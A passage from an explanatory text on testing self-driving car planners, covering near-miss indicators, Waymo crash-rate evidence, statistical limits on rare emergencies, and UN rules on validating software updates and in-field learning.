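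Neither measure would necessarily flag a car that passes the van at 50 km/h, because nobody is in front of it until A and B appear. A better warning sign for this case would be how often a car passes hidden spots too fast to stop for someone stepping out. That happens on ordinary trips, so a fleet would collect useful data within days.

Crash reports also need mileage data before they can yield a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study of 736 crashes with the automation engaged. Researchers judged only 22% of them serious enough for a police report. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

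This is strong evidence about crashes in general but weak evidence about rare emergencies. If several people stepped out together once every 10 million miles, a figure invented for illustration, the 50 million miles would contain about five such cases. Handling all five correctly would support only the claim that the failure rate in such cases is below 45%.

### Systems that learn while in use

All this evidence concerns one version of the software. If the network's parameters kept changing on the road, the 3,000 successful trials would have tested a planner that was no longer in use. A planner that learned from passengers' complaints about hard braking might, for example, become slower to brake for A and B. Two cars of the same model could also behave differently after driving in different cities.

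A UN working document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, states that regulated safety systems do not train themselves step by step in the field. Developers can retrain the network on data from the fleet, but the result is a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. Manufacturers have to distribute it under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates.

That document describes how the industry works under existing rules, so it does not establish that Regulation No. 185 itself bans learning in use. The adopted text combines the main proposal with amendments from June 2026, which changed the requirements for fallbacks and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer would need to read both the proposal and the amendments before treating the ban as explicit.

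The rules for model updates may also change. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an audited management system for AI, covering training data, testing and changes to the model. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need to repeat the approval for each update. This would let manufacturers correct a dangerous fault quickly, but a new version can behave differently in cases its developers did not mean to change. An update that reduced false alarms might also alter the order in which the car avoids A, B and C. Testing every version on the same set of group-pedestrian cases, kept secret from the developers, would show whether that order had changed.
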